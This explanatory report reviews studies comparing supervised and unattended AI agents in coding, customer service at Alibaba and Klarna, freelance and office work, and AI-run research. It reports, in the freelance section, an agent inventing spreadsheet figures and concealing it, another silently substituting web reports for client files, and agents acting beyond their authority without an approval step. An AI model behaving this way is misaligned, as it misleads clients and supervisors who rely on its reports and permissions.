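*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, perhaps because the tasks were smaller and better defined. Those from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments than human ones. But comments are a reliable sign of human attention only if the count excludes bots, which wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

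All these counts miss some agent work because, as Robbes and colleagues point out, agents leave only partial traces on GitHub, and developers can change the settings that make an agent sign its commits. The figures show how often no second person reviewed the code, but the developer who started the agent may have read every line before opening the pull request. Only code that reaches users without any human having read it would count as fully autonomous, and its share of agent code is still unknown.

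### One engineer and 64 agents

One project from May 2026 shows how much agents can do under good conditions. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had troubled the project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines. He did it in 11 days by running up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at once.

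The pull request added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the usual way. Instead, at least two other agents checked each coding agent's work for faults. These reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. The new version then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks.

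Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and had Claude change the process when something went wrong, which amounts to exception supervision. Two minutes into the first full run, for instance, the agents began to overwrite one another's work, and he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible.

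Sumner states that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June, and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked his own copy in July and found a Bun version number that had not yet been publicly released. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the new code, but not that it has fewer faults than the old code.

A single success shows that something can be done, but not how often it would work. This one also had unusual advantages, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, the tests did not depend on the programming language, and the person in charge had written the original. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reason to present the model well. Engineers whose attempts failed are also less likely to publish an account.

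Demirer and colleagues' calculation holds human effort fixed and assumes that more code cannot replace it. The Bun case is still relevant to this bottleneck because tests and AI reviewers did most of the checking that would otherwise have needed people, and work estimated to take a year took less than two weeks. A team designing a new product has no old version to compare with and no finished set of tests, so people still have to decide whether the agent built what they wanted.

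## What happens to customers when AI handles the chat and a person supervises?

In the main experiment on this arrangement, chats got shorter and customers rated them lower, but the experiment found no clear rise in customers coming back with the same problem. A bad reply reaches the customer at once, unlike a bad pull request, so the supervisor has to step in early or repair the damage.

The experiment took place in August 2024 on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Seven months earlier, Alibaba had tested an AI on the same site that advised workers but never wrote to customers. Together the two experiments nearly compare a copilot with exception supervision in live customer service, although other things changed between them besides the AI's autonomy.

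### AI as the worker's adviser

The usual baseline for AI in customer service is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 support workers whose company introduced a conversational AI assistant in stages to help them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Customers also asked for a manager less often, according to a summary of an early version of the paper by ITIF (2023), a US think tank. Because the AI only assisted workers, the study doesn't show how well it would have done alone. The assistant is also several generations old, since the first draft of the paper dates from April 2023.

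Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found smaller gains in the first Alibaba experiment. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 workers, randomly chosen from 5,940 with less than a year in the job. The two groups handled about 2.56 million chats in that period about returns, refunds and other problems with orders. At the start of a chat, the assistant showed the worker a diagnosis and a proposed solution. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

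| | Having the assistant | Using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Chat duration (elapsed time) | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Repeat contact within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

The columns differ because workers used the suggestions in only about 22% of chats. Workers chose when to use them, so comparing those chats directly with the rest would be misleading. Ni and colleagues scaled up the effect of randomly assigned access to estimate the effect on workers who used the assistant because they had been offered it.

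Alibaba's standard procedures limit what a worker may offer, which is probably why the assistant didn't reduce repeat contacts. If the rules forbid a refund, a quicker diagnosis doesn't help the customer who wants one.

As in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the weakest workers gained most. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the experiment and fell by 0.28 among the fifth with the highest. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines, since the best workers who used it replied 8.6% more slowly and spent more time away in other chats.

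The direction is believable, but the sizes are hard to reconcile with the overall result. The second and third fifths gained 0.19 and 0.08, and the fourth showed no significant change. If the fifths count about equally and the fourth's effect was near zero, the average is about +0.16, nearly four times the reported +0.042. Regression to the mean may explain part of this, because workers who have just had an unlucky run of ratings tend to improve without help, and those who have had a lucky run tend to slip.

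### The AI in front and the worker behind

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed the second experiment, which covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, rather than customers, to two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 workers supervised an AI agent on some of their chats, and 345 handled all their chats themselves. Neither group had the agent in the first two weeks of August, so the researchers could compare how each group changed.

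Software first sorted the incoming chats. Standard problems were "AI-eligible", and the rest went to a person as before. In the supervised group, the AI agent asked customers with eligible problems questions and applied the same standard procedures as workers. Each of these chats had a designated worker who could watch it while handling others. Workers had about three chats open at a time.

A chat could pass from the agent to the worker in three ways. One program scanned the customer's messages for frustration, and a second checked for requests the agent could no longer handle. The worker could also take over without an alert. After any takeover, the worker finished the chat.

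In one example from the paper, a customer paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent guessed that the question was about a closed transaction, apologised, then followed its script and told the customer that the refund had gone through without a problem. A worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

The main results compare supervised workers with workers who had no agent:

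| | AI-eligible chats | Chats people handled themselves | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration (elapsed time) | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

The repeat-contact result for eligible chats is weak evidence that the agent solved problems as well as people did. Given the standard error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues grouped the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

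The time saving across the whole operation was also modest, at 3.2%, or about 15 seconds on an average chat of 462 seconds. This is elapsed time, which is not a good measure of how much working time the supervisors spent on the agent's chats.

Average ratings across all chats held steady because customers with harder problems, who still chatted with a person, became slightly happier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention, since workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. That drop is small next to the average of more than 200 seconds away, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

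Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but according to Wang and colleagues, pay for eligible chats depended only on the number of chats. A worker with both a difficult chat and an agent's chat open therefore had a financial reason to concentrate on the difficult one. Whatever the cause, the better service went to customers who didn't deal with the agent.

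### Four ways a supervised chat could go

To see where ratings fell, Wang and colleagues divided the agent's chats by how they went. They matched each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They based the matches on problem type, customer history, the mood and urgency of the first message, and the worker's past performance.

The paper overstates the largest time saving. Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is roughly accurate for small changes but not for large ones. A coefficient of −0.646 means chats were about 48% shorter (e^−0.646 ≈ 0.52), not 64.6%. The table gives both figures.

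| What happened | Share of chats | Duration as reported | Duration converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Alert for a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over without an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
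| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |

People took over in 65% of the agent's chats. Their intervention worked well for technical problems. Customers waited longer because the AI tried first, but they rated the service about the same as if a person had handled the chat from the start.

Emotional escalations had the worst ratings but were rare. About two-thirds of the total drop in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone, after weighting each group's change by its share of chats. Even a perfect response to every frustration alert would therefore have left most of the drop.

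Customers in the unescalated chats gave low ratings but did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the agent communicated. That is plausible, but customers who gave up on their problem would not have come back either.

These four comparisons are less reliable than the main results because Alibaba did not randomly choose which chats would escalate. The matching accounts for how a chat began but not for how it developed. Chats are in the frustration group because the customer became unhappy, while many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm, so the comparison exaggerates the harm. Customers in that group also seem to have been more eager to leave a rating, since 23% of the chats in that comparison had one, versus 15% to 17% in the others.

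For the chats that nobody took over, the bias is probably in the opposite direction and favours the AI. These chats exclude many of the conversations that went wrong, while the matched human chats include good and bad ones. A loss of 0.858 points despite this advantage suggests that many customers disliked the service even when no alert went off.

### Why a late takeover fails

Wang and colleagues found that emotional escalations came later in the chat, after negative feeling had built up, while technical escalations and workers' own takeovers came much earlier. A technical alert can go off as soon as a request goes beyond what the agent can handle, when the customer may still be patient, but a frustration alert can only go off after the customer has become frustrated.

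The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of the delay before a worker stepped in. After a frustration alert, workers handled about five rounds of messages, or 43% of the chat, so the customer had already been through nearly seven rounds with the agent. The same calculation gives about three rounds before a technical alert and three to four before a worker stepped in unprompted.

By then the worker has to solve the original problem and deal with the customer's anger at having explained it several times. Customers rate the whole experience, so a good final answer may not make up for a bad start.

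Wang and colleagues' second explanation is that workers try less hard when a chat looks lost. After frustration alerts, workers averaged 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other escalated chats. A language model grading the transcripts rated them proactive in 44% of these chats, compared with about 57% of the others, though they were equally empathetic in both groups.

The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. One fewer message could mean that the worker had given up or that an angry customer had left. The worker also had a smaller share of the conversation, but joining later would cause that regardless of effort.

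In the table, early intervention by workers is associated with a smaller loss in ratings and perhaps fewer repeat contacts, but workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked those they could fix. Alibaba could measure the effect of timing itself by randomly lowering the frustration alert's threshold for some chats. Lower thresholds would also produce more false alarms and take up more of the workers' time that the agent is meant to save.

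Alibaba could instead have some workers only supervise the agent's chats. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice trouble sooner, but warn that dealing mostly with angry customers could exhaust them and that they might lose the skills they need to take over. Specializing would also remove the benefit to the chats that people handle themselves, if that benefit came from workers having more attention to spare.

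### What would happen without the supervisor?

The August experiment cannot answer this, because it had no group in which the agent worked unsupervised. The chats that nobody took over are a poor substitute, because they were the ones in which neither the software nor the worker saw a reason to step in. About 73% of them were about payments, compared with only about 7% of all chats. An unsupervised agent would have had to finish the other 65% of chats too, including those that had already exceeded its abilities. The supervisors were therefore probably very valuable, but the experiment did not measure how valuable.

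The August experiment also doesn't fully show how supervision compares with a copilot. In February, Alibaba had given the advisory assistant to all the workers in the earlier trial. If the August control group had it too, the experiment compared exception supervision with a copilot, but Wang and colleagues say only that this group handled chats without the agent. Subtracting one experiment's results from the other's would not solve the problem, because the first covered new workers and problems with orders, while the second covered a broader group of workers and, on the AI side, mainly payment questions.

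Researchers can remove the supervisor completely in tests with simulated customers, but those tests leave out real customers like those who lost patience at Alibaba. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing unattended AI with real people in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, a study of phone calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on their loans. They ran a randomised field experiment and also compared borrowers on either side of a cutoff that determined who called them. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay.

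Much of the gap closed when people took over from the AI on the sixth day a payment was late. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom people had always called. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Here too, the human takeover repaired only part of the damage. However, persuading someone to pay a debt is different from answering a question about a refund, and the calling system may be considerably older than the paper.

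The Alibaba test was also limited to eligible chats, which made up only 5.8% of the volume, so it provides little evidence about giving an agent most of a company's customer service. Alibaba built the agent in May 2024, and a current model should need to hand over fewer technical problems and might recognise frustration sooner. It is less clear that customers would rate it as highly as a person, because much of the drop in ratings in 2024 came from chats the agent could already finish.

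### Klarna's partial return to human service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated a much larger share of its customer service than Alibaba did in the experiment. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total (reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched people on customer satisfaction, reduced repeat inquiries by 25% and cut the time customers needed to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a $40 million benefit.

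These figures come from Klarna itself, which wanted to promote the product and published them the year before it went public. The assistant and the human agents also probably handled different kinds of requests. If the assistant finished the simple ones and people got the rest, as at Alibaba, it would look faster and more popular than if both had handled the same mix. The satisfaction claim is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's results, where customers rated even the agent's smoothest chats well below comparable human ones. Klarna may have had a better assistant or easier questions, and the published figures do not separate the two.

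In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost, which resulted in "lower quality". He called investing in human support the way forward, according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began testing a service in which people could work remotely when they chose. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know they could always reach a human.

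Klarna's assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries during the pilot, according to the trade publication CX Dive, although some accounts treat the pilot as the end of the company's experiment with automation. Klarna meant the new remote workers to replace people it already employed through outside contractors. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff and had saved a total of $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). In early 2026, he still expected the company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

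So Klarna kept the automation and tried to improve the human service behind it. This fits the Alibaba finding that people could rescue technical failures if they took over early. But it is unclear from Siemiatkowski's remark about quality whether the problem was in the assistant's chats, the handover or the outsourced human service. A company could find out by randomly sending some customers straight to a person and comparing their ratings, repeat contacts and cost per resolved problem with those of customers who made the same kind of request to the assistant.

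## How do supervised and unattended agents compare on office and freelance work?

Unattended agents finish office and freelance work far faster and more cheaply than people, but much of their output is not good enough to use. Quality is usually higher when an expert directs the agent or checks its work. In several of these comparisons, however, the experts also had more time or information than the unattended agents, so it is hard to tell how much the supervision itself contributed.

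### Fast, cheap and sometimes made up

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same 16 computer tasks, ranging from checking attendance records to designing a company's web page. They hired three freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

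The agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers. Some agents may have finished early because they failed, but the saving was almost the same (88.3%) on tasks that both completed successfully. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90% less). These averages include tasks the agent failed, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

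A client who has to replace failed work saves much less. Suppose the $2.39 agent gets 40% of tasks right and a freelancer redoes the rest for $24.79 each. The average cost is then $17.26 per task (2.39 + 0.6 × 24.79), a saving of 30% instead of 90%. If finding the failures costs more than about $7.50 per task, it would be cheaper to hire the freelancer from the start.

Agents' mistakes can be difficult to find because some agents hid their failures. In one task, which is easy for a person, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the images, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers and did not mention this even in its reasoning. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports its client had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. That did little harm because the reports were public, but it could be a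 serious problem with private files.

A supervisor watching the agent might not have noticed either. Wang and colleagues wrote software that turns an agent's actions into a list of steps in plain language, but the descriptions often just repeated the instructions. An entry might describe a program that extracts data from five receipts when the program contained five invented records, which would give the supervisor no reason to step in.

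### Progress on longer freelance projects

Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, shows how much unattended work has improved since. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. The main score, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

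The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

This is rapid progress, but the best agent still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. Some of the work that fell short may still have been useful, since a client might accept a slightly worse animation at a fraction of the price. The index doesn't include a test in which an expert reviews the agent's work before delivery, so it can't show how many of the failures a person could have fixed with little effort.

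### Using AI for one step or for the whole job

Wang and colleagues let the freelancers they hired use any tools they liked, and the freelancers used AI in about a quarter of their work sessions. People who used it for a particular step, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who did not use AI. People who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower because they spent much of their time checking and debugging the result.

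The slowdown is weak evidence against delegating whole tasks. A quarter of 48 sessions is about 12, and three-quarters of those were step-by-step use, so only about three people handed over the whole task. They chose to do so, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they knew less about the task. People who lack the skill to do a task would probably also be slow to check it.

Wang and colleagues also deliberately divided a task between a person and an agent. The Manus agent had failed a data-analysis job because it got stuck finding the right files. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. But the researchers already knew where the agent would get stuck, and a manager assigning a new task usually doesn't know that.

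### Paying for an expert's check

Tendem is a commercial service in which an AI agent does most of a job and a human expert approves risky steps, corrects drafts or takes over when the agent gets stuck. This configuration is mainly approval-gated. *Tendem* (Toloka Team, 2025) compares the service with Upwork freelancers and with ChatGPT Agent working alone. All three did the same 94 tasks, such as collecting business contacts, cleaning up data and writing market research reports.

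| | AI with experts (Tendem) | Freelancers | AI alone (ChatGPT Agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ready for the client | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Mediocre, needs some edits | 16.0% | 25.5% | 19.1% |
| Bad, needs substantial rework | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Declined | 1.1% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Median elapsed time | 16.5 hours | 35 hours | About 6 minutes |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48.00 | Subscription |

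Toloka ran the test and sells Tendem, so it had an interest in the outcome. It hired the evaluators through its own network, and one person graded each task. The evaluators did not see which system produced each result. This reduces the risk of favouritism, but Toloka still chose the tasks and the competitors.

The choice of competitors probably helped Tendem. Toloka generally hired the cheapest freelancer with a job-success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer, and better-paid freelancers might have done better. The AI-only side used ChatGPT Agent instead of Tendem's own agent, so the 34-point gap in good results reflects both the experts' work and any difference between the agents. Toloka could have measured the experts' contribution more directly by testing its own agent without them.

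Tendem, the hybrid, cut median time by 53% compared with freelancers, but it was not clearly cheaper. Its median price was lower, but a few difficult jobs that needed a lot of expert work pushed its average price above theirs. Dividing each average price by the share of good results gives about $93 per good result from Tendem and $90 from freelancers, so a company that buys many such jobs would pay about the same either way.

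ChatGPT Agent took six minutes, so a client who can recognise a good result could also try the agent first and pay for an expert only if it fails, with very little time lost. This would work badly for the tasks where the results included invented sources or left out required items, since a client might not notice either problem without redoing the research.

### Finding the right files and asking the right questions

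Tests of office work often make the job easier by giving the agent everything it needs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, which covers tasks from a range of professions. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score higher to be more useful. But they argue that even high scores would not mean that an agent could do a whole job unattended, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

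In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made agents find the material themselves. They built simulated workspaces for five jobs, such as logistics manager and researcher, and filled them with thousands of files, including old drafts and badly named folders. On 100 tasks, 20 experts who could use agents as assistants met 80.7% of the grading criteria. The best agent working alone, DeepAgent with the GLM-5.1 model, met 61.0%.

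The average agent met 51.4% of the criteria on easy tasks, 46.0% on medium ones and 35.7% on hard ones. The experts' results did not fall much as the tasks became harder, and the best agent stayed between 59% and 62% at all three levels. The average therefore overstates how much difficulty affects a strong agent. The best agent still scored about 20 points below the experts overall.

Partial scores also make unattended work look more finished than it is. Tasks had about 19 criteria on average, and the best agent met all of them on only 16 of the 100 tasks. A report that meets 17 of 19 criteria may need only a quick edit, or it may be based on outdated sales figures. The most common faults were missing content and reasoning errors, which a reviewer can easily overlook in a well-formatted document.

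The experts clearly added something to what the agents could do alone. But Tang and colleagues did not test experts working without AI, so the agents may have contributed a lot to the 80.7% or almost nothing. Another AI agent graded the work, which could have favoured either side.

A data-science contest had similar results. Luo, Du and colleagues (*AgentDS Technical Report*, 2026) set 17 prediction problems from six industries; examples include forecasting demand and detecting insurance fraud. Twenty-nine teams took part in October 2025 and could use any AI tools. The researchers later ran three autonomous tools, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on the same problems.

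They scored each entry by its rank on each problem. If n teams entered, the team in place r scored (n + 1 − r) / n, so third place out of 20 was worth 0.9. A team that skipped a problem got zero for it.

| Entrant | Overall score | Place among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best human-led team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind, autonomous | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code, autonomous | 0.458 | 10th |
| Julius AI, autonomous | 0.382 | 11th |
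| Median team | 0.156 | |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that the best teams beat every agent, but the agents scored far above the median team. Both comparisons have flaws. Skipped problems pull down the median, so it is a poor measure of how well an ordinary team works. The agents had ten minutes per problem, or less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. The researchers also invented the data and designed it so that standard methods would do badly, which favours people who know the industry.

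The teams' reports describe what people contributed. In the hospital problems, several participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the agents could not have learned from the data alone. Others chose a model that scored slightly lower in their own tests because they suspected the higher-scoring one would do worse on new data. Some teams had started with fully autonomous agents and abandoned them, in one case partly because of the cost. These accounts plausibly explain the gap, but confirming that would require a controlled experiment that gave both sides the same time and number of attempts.

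### When more human involvement stops helping

Wu and colleagues came closer to changing only the human role. On their test, HAS-Bench, they ran the same 397 tasks with the agent alone and with the agent in an equal partnership with a user simulated by GPT-4.1, whom it could ask for information, feedback or permission. The table averages the results over six areas of work, including retail service, coding and research.

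| Model | Solved alone | Solved in partnership | Failed tasks rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.1% | 23.9% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 20.8% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Partnership helped four of the five models. The weakest, DeepSeek-V3, solved 17% of the tasks it had failed alone, but it gained little overall because it also failed tasks it had previously solved.

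The most striking result comes from just 30 research tasks. GPT-4.1 failed 26 of them alone but solved 17 of those when working with a simulated user, a rescue rate of 65.4%. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 rescued none. It usually delivered a finished proposal without consulting the user much, so it benefited little from the opportunity for human input.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with a simulated user who volunteered information. The success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding, but only from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. Across both areas, the partnership solved 27 tasks it had failed without the extra input, and failed 13 it had solved. In those 13, the input had often come too early or distracted the agent. However, the simulated user gave the information at a fixed point in each task, whereas a real colleague could have waited for a better moment.

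Results also depended on how the user could intervene. On 35 tasks with an action that required permission, such as changing a booking, the agent never acted without approval when the simulated user could only grant or refuse permission. When the user could only answer questions or only give feedback, the agent stayed within its authority about half the time, so neither was a substitute for an approval step. Questions worked best when the agent lacked information, and feedback worked best when a draft needed repeated correction.

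Real people may behave quite differently from GPT-4.1. Wu and colleagues found that changing only the simulated user's personality shifted the coding success rate by about 22 points. The test also builds in some of the benefit, because the simulated user often knows facts that the agent can get only by asking. The results are better evidence of which kinds of help suit which problems than of how much a real employee would add.

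*Collaborative Gym* (2024) recruited real people who needed a travel plan, a data analysis or a literature survey, and had them work with a GPT-4o agent. Real users bring needs and preferences that a simulation may miss. In one part, participants first took turns with the agent, then did a comparable task in which either side could act at any time. Because everyone in that part followed the same order, practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference in their ratings of the two versions.

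### An AI interviewer and a human decision

The strongest evidence from real office work comes from hiring. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The AI conducted its interviews alone, but a person reviewed them before they could affect an applicant's chances.

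Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it 30 days later, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

Starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same percentage, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as other new employees. This makes it less likely that offers rose only because the AI's interviews made weak candidates look better. However, a month is too short to show how well these hires did the job.

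The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, and the AI interviewer was the recruitment company's own product, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The result may not carry over to senior posts, where interviews would depend less on a standard set of questions.

The arrangement also moved some of the human work to a later stage. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the calls. The company still saved recruiters' time if the extra reviewing took less time than the interviews they no longer held. Because people made every hiring decision, the experiment doesn't show whether the AI could also have chosen employees well.

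## Does human guidance improve AI-run scientific research?

Human guidance probably improves AI-run research, but the direct comparisons are weak evidence. In one, a handful of researchers guided models that are now obsolete, and in another, a prepared script replaced the human. Studies of unattended research are more informative about where guidance might help. Agents can now do nearly all the engineering in a computational study, but they tend to drop good ideas too early and to draw conclusions that their experiments don't support.

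A research project involves choosing a question, designing a study, carrying it out, interpreting the results and judging whether the work is good enough to publish or act on. Even when developers call a system fully autonomous, people usually choose the question or judge the work.

### The same agents with and without a researcher

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that turns a research idea into code and a written report. A person supplied the idea in both modes, and in autonomous mode the agents did everything else. In what the paper calls co-pilot mode, a researcher checked the output of each stage, from the literature review to the final report, and either let the agents continue or gave them advice and had them repeat the stage. Despite its name, this is an approval-gated configuration, because people had a say in the design, interpretation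 and final judgement but left the execution to the agents.

Ten doctoral students reviewed 15 papers the agents had written on their own, using three OpenAI models to address five set questions. Outside researchers later scored the papers written with human guidance. Both groups of reviewers used the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where accepted papers average about 5.9 out of 10.

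| Model | Mode | Overall score (out of 10) | Computing cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Autonomous | 3.5 | $2.33 |
| o1-mini | Autonomous | 3.8 | $7.51 |
| o1-preview | Autonomous | 4.0 | $13.10 |
| o1-mini | Guided | 4.38 | Not given |

With the same model, human guidance added 0.58 points. Switching the autonomous system from GPT-4o to o1-preview added almost as much, 0.5 points. The switch was probably cheaper than guidance too, since the costs cover only computing, and an hour of a researcher's time would normally cost more than any of them.

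Human guidance raised the papers' soundness score from 1.7 out of 4 for the autonomous o1-mini papers to 2.38, but the contribution score fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.13. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that much of the human effort went into presentation, but soundness improved more than presentation or clarity did.

The overall gain could easily be due to chance, because the sample seems small. The guided scores come in steps of 0.25 points, which would fit four researchers with two papers each. Also, half of the guided papers were on topics the researchers chose themselves, while all the autonomous papers were on assigned questions.

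The people who guided the agents were less impressed than the outside reviewers. They rated the experiments in their papers 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the autonomous o1-mini papers, and complained that it was hard to get the agents to do exactly what they wanted. They may have been stricter because they were comparing the results with their own plans. The models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

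### Guidance at six points or at all 23

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *AutoResearchClaw*. They ran their system, which divides a project into 23 stages, on the same ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of guidance. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Where the system received guidance | Stages | Valid papers from 10 topics | Average quality | Accepted papers |
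|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six key decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 25% without human guidance and 87.5% with guidance at six decision points. These rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, the rates are 20% and 70%, still a large difference.

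The six decisions were which literature to use, which hypotheses to test, how to design the experiment, how to interpret the results, what to claim in the draft and whether the paper was good enough. The system wrote and ran the code on its own.

One topic shows what guidance could add. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimate how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. Working alone, it planned to compare eight methods, got exactly zero error and zero variation for every one, and wrote the paper anyway. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed an automatic check against invented numbers, but they could not be used to tell which method was best. The guidance was to make sure that the methods gave different results and that the slowest one would finish in time. The guided paper scored 8, compared with 4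 for the unguided one.

Human guidance fixed different problems before and after the experiment. Beforehand, it could reduce an unrealistic plan to a feasible size, in one case from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Afterward, it could keep the claims consistent with the measurements, but it could not supply evidence that the experiment had failed to produce.

It is harder to explain why guidance at every stage did so much worse than guidance at six. According to the paper, schedules gave the same guidance at any stage they shared, so the 23-stage schedule should have included everything in the six-stage one, plus 17 approvals. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise. But a bare approval gives the agents almost nothing to react to, so it is surprising that 17 of them would lower the score by two points. Chance is a plausible alternative, because the system ran each topic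 only once per schedule. Elsewhere in the paper, keeping the best of three unguided runs per topic was enough to raise average quality to 5.62, although only three papers were good enough to be accepted.

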